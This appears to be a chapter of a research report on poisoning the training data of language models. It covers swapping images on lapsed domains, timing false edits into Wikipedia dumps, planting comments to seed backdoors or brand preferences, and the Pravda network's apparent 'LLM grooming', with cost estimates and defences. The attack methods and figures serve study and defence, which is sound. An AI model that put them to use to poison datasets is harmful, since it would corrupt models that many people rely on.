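The standard protection against changed files is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. Hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash.

The dataset's publisher computes the hash of each picture when first collecting it, and releases the hashes along with the links:

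h = H(x)

Here x is the original picture and H is the hash function. A downloader who receives a picture x′ computes H(x′) and discards the picture unless the result equals h. Someone who buys the domain can still serve a different picture, but it will fail the check.

Hashing images takes little compute, but a strict check discards a lot of good data because websites often resize, crop and re-encode their images, which changes the hashes. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who applied the check would have lost about 60 percent of the available images to guard against an attack that nobody had seen.

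A perceptual hash depends on what a picture looks like rather than on its exact data, so it tolerates small changes. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Checking pictures against them would keep most of the harmless ones, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION datasets) now publish cryptographic hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool that had apparently sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

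Six out of ten is a good response to a warning, but it doesn't measure how many people check the hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already included hashes before the study, but for each dataset, the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". In situational terms, the maintainers supplied a safeguard but left its use to users, who had a good reason to skip it.

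IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies have since issued as guidance, recommends that publishers attach hashes to all raw data and that downloaders discard anything that fails the hash check. It also recommends that publishers periodically download their own datasets again and remove or flag whatever has changed. These repeat checks would protect even users who never check a hash, provided that publishers do them often enough.

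A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, so it gives no protection against content that was already bad when the publisher collected it. A poisoner who already owns a website can put up altered pictures before the dataset's makers collect them, and those pictures will then have valid hashes. Similarly, if COYO-700M's makers had computed hashes on the day of release by downloading everything again, they would have approved whatever the new owners of lapsed domains were serving. Hashes must also be computed from the pictures themselves, but those in one version of LAION-5B covered only the text of the address and caption.

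Reviewers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw in security methods. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. The objection is fair as a point about computer science, but the reply matters more for prevention, because situational crime prevention deals with openings that persist even though a remedy is known.

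### Editing Wikipedia before it is copied

Wikipedia discourages crawlers from copying its live site, so it offers complete copies for download, known as dumps. A false edit often lasts only a few minutes before another editor restores the earlier text. If the dump process copies the page during those minutes, the false text stays in that dump permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for a deliberate attempt to get a false edit into a dump this way.

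The attacker has to know when an article will be copied, and in 2022 this was easy to predict. English Wikipedia started a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the starting time. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and the run took nearly a day. An article copied six hours into one run would be copied about six hours into the next. The researchers predicted most copying times to within 30 minutes, and they allowed another 30 because they could only estimate the true times.

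They then measured how long bad edits last, using 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022. About 32 percent of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. By combining the two measurements, they estimated the share of articles in which a well-timed edit would get into the dump:

share captured = average over all articles of (1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (1 − probability that an editor reverts it first)

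A malicious Wikipedia edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early is more likely to be reverted before the snapshot is taken. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these risks could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia articles.

This figure is closer to the chance that a single edit succeeds than to the share of Wikipedia that one person could poison, though people sometimes read it as the latter. At that rate, planting the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor would take about 3,800 edits within a day or so, and Wikipedia's rate limits and blocks would probably stop anyone long before that. Frontrunning is better suited to someone who wants to change a handful of articles on one subject. Even that may not affect a modern model much, because Wikipedia makes up a very small share of modern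 corpora, down from over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model.

The figure is also deliberately conservative. Whenever the researchers were unsure exactly when an article had been copied, they assumed whatever was worse for the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article. But they chose the best timing with hindsight, which could make the figure too high, though they think an attacker with more past data could do about as well.

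The estimate leaves out bad edits that nobody reverts. A plausible false statement in an obscure article may stay there for months, so the attacker doesn't need to predict when the snapshot will be taken. Frontrunning therefore helps an attacker most with the crude or conspicuous edits that Wikipedia is good at removing.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other Wikipedias, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

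### Patrols as guardians

Volunteers and bots watch Wikipedia's recent changes and revert bad edits. As guardians, they are effective against ordinary vandalism even though they act after the event. Champion (2020), in *Characterizing Online Vandalism*, studied Wikipedia vandals as people making rational choices, and observed that vandalism gives them "asymmetric power" over things that a powerful organisation may have put much effort into making. Quick reverts reduce the reward because few readers see the damage. A poisoner targeting a dump doesn't need readers, and a revert made ten minutes after the page is copied leaves the poisoned text in the dump.

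The best evidence on what these guardians contribute comes from four outages of ClueBot NG, one of the most active anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia, in the first half of 2011. Each lasted between several days and several weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared these periods with normal operation. Without the bot, other editors and tools eventually removed the bad edits it would have caught, but the time before a revert almost doubled.

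The other guardians filled the gap, which is reassuring for Wikipedia's readers, but for a dump the delay matters more than the eventual repair. Still, doubling the delay may change less than expected. About 35 percent of the reverts that Carlini and colleagues measured took more than 30 minutes. If every revert took twice as long, that 35 percent would take more than an hour, compared with 32 percent now. An actual outage would not delay all reverts equally, because a bot removes some edits almost at once that might otherwise last for hours. A bot is also likely to be best at spotting obvious vandalism, and a careful poisoner would avoid anything resembling it.

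Measurements from 2021 and 2022 give a more recent picture of how fast the patrols work than the 2011 outages do. Half of the reverts came within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day. The average was much longer than the median, at 2.5 hours, because a minority of bad edits stay up for a very long time.

Patrollers have since had to deal with text written by language models. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, and in March 2026 it banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copyediting and translation. The ban lets patrollers remove such text without having to disprove it. It also gives them more to look for, and it is unclear how this has affected the speed of reverts.

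### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. Both force a poisoner to keep a bad edit in place for longer, which gives the patrols time to find it.

One is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker would no longer know when an article's turn would come and would have to keep the edit alive throughout the run. If editors take an average time Δ to revert a bad edit, and the run lasts for a time T, the protected share of articles is roughly:

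1 − Δ/T = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 percent

This would take Wikimedia little effort. The remaining 10 percent is more than the 6.5 percent that the researchers estimated for the existing order, but the two figures aren't really comparable because 6.5 percent is a deliberate underestimate. A fairer comparison is with the third or so of bad edits that last an hour, the time a well-informed attacker would need. By that measure, random order would cut the chance of success by about two thirds. Spreading the run over several days would cut it further, but some articles in the dump would then be days older than others. An attacker who restored the edit after every revert would weaken the protection.

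The other change is for Wikimedia to delay releasing its copy of each article by, say, a day, and to apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on the figures for English Wikipedia, extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent, so a fifth as many would remain. The corrections must come from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete good material.

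Waiting looks like the better of the two options. A one-day delay hardly matters to a developer who will spend months preparing a model, and it lets the patrols' existing work protect the dump. But Wikimedia would have to decide whom to trust and to write and maintain extra software.

Neither change helps with edits that nobody recognises as bad. The IC3 guidance recommends both but warns that subtle edits may look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model. An attacker could also target articles that few people watch, or languages with few moderators.

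### Wikipedia's dumps since the warning

The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's staff acknowledged it. The dumps have since changed considerably, apparently for other reasons.

In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish a new set of article exports and to produce dumps once a month instead of twice, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. In another entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, Wikimedia's engineers said they aimed to guarantee a certain level of service and to switch off the old export system, and they did not mention poisoning.

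Monthly dumps halve the number of snapshots a poisoner can target, but a bad edit that gets into one now stays in the latest dump for twice as long.

The new system may also have changed how easy the timing is to predict. It takes its text from a central store, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a table of current page versions that the system updates every day and uses as a step towards the exports. An attacker might then need to know only when the daily update happens, which could be easier to predict than the time for each article, or harder if the update time varies. An outside measurement like the one from 2022 would show which is the case.

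The old weakness may persist anyway. Wikimedia's engineers said in early 2026 that they had no plan to remove the old system's main article file, which many existing tools use. NVIDIA's data-preparation tool Curator, for example, finds Wikipedia's dated dumps, downloads them and extracts the text, according to its documentation.

An experimental Wikimedia service that publishes recent additions and changes appears to leave out those made in the 12 hours before each run, a small precedent for a waiting period. Based on the 2022 figures, that delay would give editors time to catch most of the bad edits they eventually catch.

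Any fix to the public dumps would protect only the developers who use them, and some may not. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers monthly snapshots and a live stream of every change. A developer who follows the stream receives a bad edit within moments but also receives the revert, so the text is clean if the revert arrives before training starts.

### Pages with no trusted copy

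Hashes work because the dataset's publisher once had the version of each picture that the downloader wants to match. The timing defences work because Wikipedia has editors who look for bad changes. An ordinary web crawl has no such reference version, and most websites have no one checking edits. A page can also change completely between two crawls for legitimate reasons, so a large change is a weak warning sign.

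Both Carlini and colleagues and the agencies behind the IC3 guidance suggest relying on agreement between sources for crawled data. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that a poisoner would have to control many of them. The agencies add that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use it for now. Few language model developers could follow this advice, since so much of their training data comes from web crawls.

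Requiring agreement between sources is also hard to combine with deduplication, because it relies on repetition as evidence, and deduplication removes repetition. Developers could count the independent sites that carry a claim before deleting the copies, but they would need a way to tell whether the sites are independent. The requirement would also remove true information that appears in only one place, and it would offer little protection against someone who can post on many websites without owning any of them.

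## Comment sections as a way into training data

Many websites let strangers add text to their pages, so a poisoner can use comment sections without buying a lapsed domain or guessing when Wikipedia's dump will reach an article.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They assumed the poisoner has only an ordinary web user's access, and so can't choose which pages a crawler visits or see a developer's code or data. Their method, HALFLIFE, is in effect a crime script with a measured probability at each step.

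### Three measured steps

HALFLIFE multiplies the chance that a crawled page has a comment section, the chance that a comment planted there comes through crawling and extraction, and the chance that the page then passes curation:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The researchers first searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for traces of comment software. They found traces on 3.4 percent of the pages, or about 6,200.

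The researchers replaced existing comments on saved pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. They didn't post on real websites because that could have harmed the owners and readers. When they ran Resiliparse, the extraction software used for Olmo 3, on the edited pages, 71.9 percent of the planted comments remained in the extracted text. As a check, they posted test comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform. The test comments appeared in both the pages' raw code and the extracted text.

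The third step used Olmo 3's public filters. Of the pages that reached each filter, 28.8 percent passed the rule-based filters, 40.4 percent passed the English-language filter and 47.1 percent passed the quality classifier. Together these let through 5.5 percent:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

Whether a page passed the filters seems to have depended far more on the rest of the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from 5.5 percent significant. A planted comment is more likely to get through under a good article. Deduplication made no difference either, presumably because the same comment under two different articles makes two different documents.

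The researchers point out that 0.13 percent of documents is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the Olmo 3 data. But to reach that figure, a poisoner would have to comment on every page with a comment section, or about 75 million pages in an archive the size of Common Crawl's from April 2026. The 0.13 percent is more useful as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### Pages tried and comments posted

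If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a poisoner who wants n documents in the corpus must make about n/p attempts. For the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, this gives:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues consider this well within the reach of automated commenting. It is also less work than it sounds, because the 190,000 pages include all those without a comment section, which a program can skip. The number of comments the poisoner has to post is much smaller:

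250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments

Even this assumes that the poisoner picks pages regardless of language. The English filter removes about 60 percent of the pages that reach it, but it does not stop someone who comments only on English pages.

Other parts of the estimate favour the poisoner. It counts every page with comment software as open to planted text, but in a larger count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429, or 23 percent, accepted comments without an account. For a poisoner who couldn't create accounts, the chance per page would fall to about 0.03 percent, and 250 documents would take more than 800,000 pages. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, and it assumes that a crawler will return to the page while the comment is still there. The figure of 6,300 therefore covers only comments that stay up until the next crawl. If site owners blocked or deleted nine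 out of ten comments, the poisoner would have to submit about 63,000.

The figure of 250 doesn't fit comments very well either, because it comes from an experiment with much longer documents. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in that experiment. The estimate of 190,000 pages combines the threshold for long gibberish documents with the survival rate of short, readable comments, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would change a model.

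### What halving a probability does

Halving any of the three probabilities doubles the number of pages a poisoner must try, but it doesn't always double the number of comments.

| Change | Who can make it | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Half as many pages have comment sections | Site owners | 380,000 | 6,300 |
| Site owners block half of the planted comments | Site owners and makers of comment software | 380,000 | 12,600 |
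| Extraction keeps half as many comments | Developers | 380,000 | 12,600 |
| Filters pass half as many pages | Developers | 380,000 | 12,600 |

Closing half of all comment sections would barely hinder a poisoner, who needs only 6,300 out of tens of millions. Blocking planted comments on the sections that remain open would be more effective. Halving all three probabilities would raise the number of pages needed to about 1.5 million, which is still possible for a program.

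Site owners already have a reason to act, because comment spam annoys their readers. There are millions of them, but most use WordPress, which was present on 85 percent of the pages with comments and on nearly four fifths of those that accepted comments without an account. A change to its default settings could therefore reach more pages than any appeal to individual owners. Graf and colleagues suggest requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and flagging repetitive comments. These measures would protect every developer who crawls the sites.

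A developer that changes its extraction or filtering protects only its own models, but doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Existing filters vary widely in how much they keep. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl responses through their reproductions of the pipelines behind three public corpora. C4's pipeline kept 15.3 percent, FineWeb's kept 8.7 percent and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2 percent. These were ordinary pages rather than pages with planted comments, so the figures can't simply replace the 5.5 percent. If pages with planted comments were kept at similar rates, a poisoner might need about 75 times as many comments to get the same number through DCLM-baseline's pipeline as through C4's.

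Strictness doesn't mean that a pipeline recognises poison. The strictest one also kept only 0.2 percent of a sample of genuine technical documentation.

HALFLIFE's estimate comes from one open pipeline, and large commercial developers disclose too little for outsiders to repeat the calculation for their models. Their crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's. Graf and colleagues expect developers of models for less widely used languages to be more exposed, because a poisoner can more easily saturate a small body of text.

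### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues also tested advertising as a way to put text on other people's websites, and found that it doesn't work. Advertising looks easier because an advertiser can buy space on thousands of pages through an automated exchange.

Of more than a million advertising slots examined on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, about 93 percent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl saves a page's code before any scripts run, while an ad exchange chooses the advertisement only when a browser runs the script.

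Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers opened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 76 percent of them held a separate frame from another website, and the browser hides the frame's contents from the surrounding page. Another 5.6 percent contained text in the page itself, but this was either stray code or topic links generated by Google, none of it written by an advertiser.

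Ad networks use frames to isolate advertisements from the page, which also happens to keep their text away from crawlers. This doesn't apply to sponsored articles or to advertisements that a publisher puts on the page itself. Buying enough of those would be difficult, though, because each publisher has some control over what appears.

Site owners could presumably protect comments in a similar way, by loading them with a script after the page opens. Zhang and colleagues found one website whose machine-generated text was missing from Common Crawl because it was loaded this way. A crawler that runs scripts could still collect the comments, unless they were also in a separate frame.

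### Separating comments from articles

Developers can get a similar result through comment-aware extraction, which treats visitors' comments differently from the main text. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments before extracting the text or filtering them separately. If the extractor recognised and dropped every comment, P(captured) would be zero, and posting more comments wouldn't help an attacker.

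Some text extractors can already exclude comment sections. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists a setting that controls whether the software treats comment sections as main content. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic web pages built with comments turned off in another extractor, Trafilatura.

Removing all comments would also discard useful text, such as a reader's correction under a news story or a working fix under a programming tutorial. It would leave little of a forum, where visitors write nearly everything. Filtering comments separately from the articles above them would keep more of this text. It would also prevent a good article from helping a planted comment pass the filter, and would let a developer find the same comment repeated across thousands of pages.

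Neither method works unless the extraction software can tell where the article ends and the comments begin, and extractors differ a good deal. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extractors and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39 percent passed with more than one. The paper recommends combining the extractors' results, which yielded up to 71 percent more text without hurting benchmark scores. A developer who does this would need to exclude comments in every extractor, since a comment dropped by one could be kept by another.

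### Recording where text came from

Graf and colleagues also propose provenance filtering, in which a developer gives less weight to pages that anyone can write on, or marks them for closer inspection. This should affect little text. If 23 percent of comment pages accept posts without an account, those pages make up less than 1 percent of all crawled pages. A poisoner could respond by creating accounts, but that takes extra work, and site owners can ban the accounts.

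Most developers don't seem to consider who could write on a particular page, which is the relevant information for planted comments. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), the usual filters check only a document's text. The exceptions are blocklists of whole domains and collections built from links that people shared on social media. Neither helps much with comments, because the site carrying the planted text may be legitimate and popular.

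A developer could also compare copies of a page from different crawls to find comments added since the last copy, and treat those pages as riskier. The developer could keep this history without storing every duplicate. *RefinedGAW* reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts, but kept records of when and where each one appeared, with links between different versions from the same address. These records were meant for studying how pages changed over time, and they would also support a check for planted text.

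A new comment is poor evidence of poisoning by itself, since honest visitors post comments every day. Similar comments appearing on many unrelated sites in the same month would be stronger evidence. A patient poisoner could spread the comments over several months, but that would mean waiting longer and giving moderators more time to find them.

### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, to get more and better text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026) calls these rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text for one family of models, more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining mix.

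Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia and checked what poison remained.

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A repeated prompt after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
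| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Praise for one company over its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes odd text, and a backdoor usually depends on odd text as its trigger. In the third row, the harmful answers survived in 70 percent of documents, but most of those documents had lost the trigger meant to produce them. A claim that one company makes better aircraft than another isn't odd, so a good paraphrase keeps it. If a developer rewrites the same page several times in different styles, the training data may even end up with more copies of the planted claim.

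Rewriting is also a weaker defence if the developer trains on the original pages too, as developers who mix rewritten and natural text may do. A trigger lost in rewriting could still reach the model through the original page.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested rewriting as a defence against poisoned fine-tuning data. Across five backdoor attacks on four models, the average success rate was 74.6 percent with no defence. Three ordinary ways of rewriting the examples lowered it to between 40 and 43 percent. Giving the rewriting model similar harmless examples to work from lowered it to 30.7 percent, and in one timing test this added 38.5 percent to the total running time. Even the 30.7 percent rate came from a test that favoured rewriting, because the models were trained only on rewritten examples. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment on a pretraining corpus.

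### Brand preferences in trained models

Graf and colleagues chose praise for a brand to test whether comment-like poison affects a model, because it had survived rewriting best. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three pairs of rivals: Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one brand, planted 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing. Poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They then tuned the models on clean data to follow instructions.

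To score each model, they swapped the names in the test exchanges and counted how often the model preferred the chosen company. Models trained without poison preferred it slightly more than half the time. The table shows how much the highest dose of poison raised that rate.

| Parameters | Shift before instruction tuning (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
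| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the largest model favoured the chosen company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent. A difference this small could partly be noise, because there were only 20 test exchanges per pair of companies. At 709 million parameters, the highest dose had less effect after tuning than a dose ten times smaller.

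The planted text in these runs looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The researchers also tried plain questions and answers, and the same text without labels. All three worked about equally well before tuning. In the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, the question-and-answer version still produced a shift of 2.2 points, but the unlabelled version, which looks most like a real comment, had no measurable effect.

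These doses are also much larger than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At HALFLIFE's survival rates, a poisoner would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the corpus. The lowest dose shifted the model by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 afterwards. The highest dose would require posting about 26 million comments.

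A larger corpus might dilute this kind of poison less than one would expect. The 65-million-parameter model at the middle dose and the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose were both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens of poison. Before tuning, their shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model's corpus was eleven times the size. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The amount of planted text may therefore matter more than its share of the corpus, as it does for backdoors, though larger models may also learn more from each example.

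It is less clear how much of the preference would remain in a finished commercial model. In these experiments, the effect mostly faded as models got larger, but in the 2024 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, planted preferences survived assistant training in larger models at the same dose. The difference may come from the tuning data, but neither study varied that data enough to tell.

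## The Pravda propaganda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material, translate it automatically and publish millions of articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and some researchers think the operators are publishing for AI models instead. If they are right, the network is the best-documented attempt by a state-aligned actor to poison training data. The operators own the sites, so they don't have to worry about moderators removing their text, as someone planting comments on other people's sites would.

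Pravda articles are in Common Crawl, and chatbots sometimes find them when searching the web. It is much less clear whether a model has learned a false claim from these articles in training.

### How the network publishes

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group, which dates from 2013, mostly carried local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 sites appeared in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and targeted Russian speakers there. Five sites with "pravda" in their names began publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries. The word is Russian for "truth", and the sites have no connection with the older Russian outlets that use it.

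The sites publish only copied material. Their software takes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies and statements from official websites, and translates them where necessary. The translations can be clumsy, and one French article rendered the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column".

In a second report that month, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea founded by Yevgeny Shevchenko. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for a client but could not identify the client. The sites had much in common with those of Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but VIGINUM could not establish a direct link.

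Within weeks of the network's exposure, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) found that it had expanded significantly in the EU. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), dates one wave of new sites to April 2024, before the European elections, and another to the following winter. Agence Europe's *EU sanctions 9 persons and 6 entities responsible for destabilising actions* reports a round of EU sanctions on 15 July 2025, and the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, names Shevchenko and TigerWeb among the targets.

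VIGINUM, the American Sunlight Project (a US nonprofit that studies disinformation) and NewsGuard (a company that rates news sites) have published figures for the network's output at different times. NewsGuard published its figure in *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*.

| Period | Sites | Articles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | The first 5 Pravda sites | 152,464 in under three months | VIGINUM |
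| January and February 2025 | 97, estimated from a sample of 10 | 3.6 million a year | American Sunlight Project |
| 2025 | 280, in 49 languages | 6.3 million | NewsGuard |

The middle figure is the least reliable. The American Sunlight Project counted what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and scaled up the result. One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the sample's 2,134 articles. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the true rate was probably higher. NewsGuard has since repeated the estimate as if it were a count for 2024. DFRLab (2025) gives a running total of more than 3.7 million articles, fewer than NewsGuard counts for 2025 alone, perhaps because the two treat translated copies differently.

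The audience is tiny by comparison. The five original sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The American site received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. Of 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites, half had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 X accounts still working in early 2025 had about 24 followers each, and all 12 followed one another.

### LLM grooming and other motives

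In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* proposed that the network was aimed mainly at software. It introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text to make language models, or programs that rely on them, more likely to reproduce a narrative. LLM grooming is belief manipulation when the text affects a model through its training data.

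The argument rests largely on how poorly the sites served human readers. They had no search function, pictures and videos overlapped, and the home pages sometimes failed to scroll, whereas the Russian state broadcaster RT runs a polished website. The operators made no visible effort to find an audience. The same article often appeared at dozens of addresses, and the sites were optimised for search engines. The American Sunlight Project also noted that the network's first Pravda domain dates from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

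It considered two other motives. One was mass saturation, in which more copies of a claim give people more chances to come across it, either on the sites themselves or in a Wikipedia article that cites them. The other was to exploit the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim they have met several times, by making the claim appear to come from many sources. The group thought the network could have all three motives at once. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) suggests a fourth motive, getting round sanctions by republishing material from banned outlets.

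The timing is weak evidence for LLM grooming. TigerWeb's founder was running automated news sites in 2013, and the 41 sites for Ukraine began appearing in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The sites may be poorly designed only because they were built cheaply. TigerWeb may also have a client who pays for volume, which would give it a reason to publish as much as possible regardless of who reads it. This explanation is conjecture, as is much of the case for grooming.

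The clearest statement of intent to influence AI models comes from a different campaign. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia, runs his own collection of pro-Kremlin websites. In January 2025 he told a round table in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", and complained that existing models had all learned from Western media. His speech shows that pro-Kremlin propagandists were discussing the idea, but not that the Pravda network's operators had adopted it.

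### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's English-language site, using addresses from the site's sitemap, a file that helps crawlers find every page. The whole archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the sitemap and a robots.txt file that allows crawlers, and partly to Common Crawl's software rating the domain more highly than before. The site was still publishing much faster than Common Crawl was copying it.

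The 40,000 pages would make up about 0.002 percent of a single archive the size of Common Crawl's from April 2026, but they are spread over many archives. If they survived curation at the average rate for Olmo 3, about one document in eighty, some 500 would reach the training mix. Pravda articles could survive at a higher rate because they are in readable prose, or at a lower rate because so many are copies. Deduplication would remove identical English articles but not their translations, which share few words with the originals. Olmo 3's training data probably contains very little of the English site, since its web data stops at the end of 2024.

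Five hundred documents is twice the number that created a gibberish backdoor in the 2025 experiments. DFRLab cites those experiments as a reason for concern, but no other text competed with the backdoor, whereas a corpus contains much accurate reporting about the war in Ukraine. DFRLab's prediction that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers therefore goes beyond its evidence. The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects and for languages with little other text.

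The researchers then tested whether propaganda in Common Crawl had reached a model. They used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no assistant training. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they could not test for Pravda articles and used other material instead.

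| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed US bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media | Pages without article text | No |
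| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, one of those that Glassbridge sites also carry | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |

The successes show that Llama trained on some copy of the RT article and the press release, but not which copy, because both texts probably appeared on many websites. The failure with Doppelgänger could mean that Meta filtered out the site, or that the model trained on its pages without memorising them. A model can also pick up a claim without being able to recite the article it came from.

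Glassbridge's news pages load their text with scripts, so Common Crawl missed it, as it misses most online advertisements. Anyone trying to reach training data could easily avoid this, so Glassbridge's operators probably weren't thinking about crawlers when they built the pages. Pravda's crawler-friendly setup is weak evidence that its operators were trying to reach training data, because sitemaps are also a normal way to attract search engines.

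Testing a newer model on Pravda articles would also be difficult because the network copies everything it publishes, so a model that completes one of its articles may have learned the text from RT or a Telegram channel. The network's translation errors might help identify the source. Its sites often spell BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", and a model that reproduced such errors along with the surrounding text would probably have trained on the network's own version.

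### How often chatbots repeat the claims

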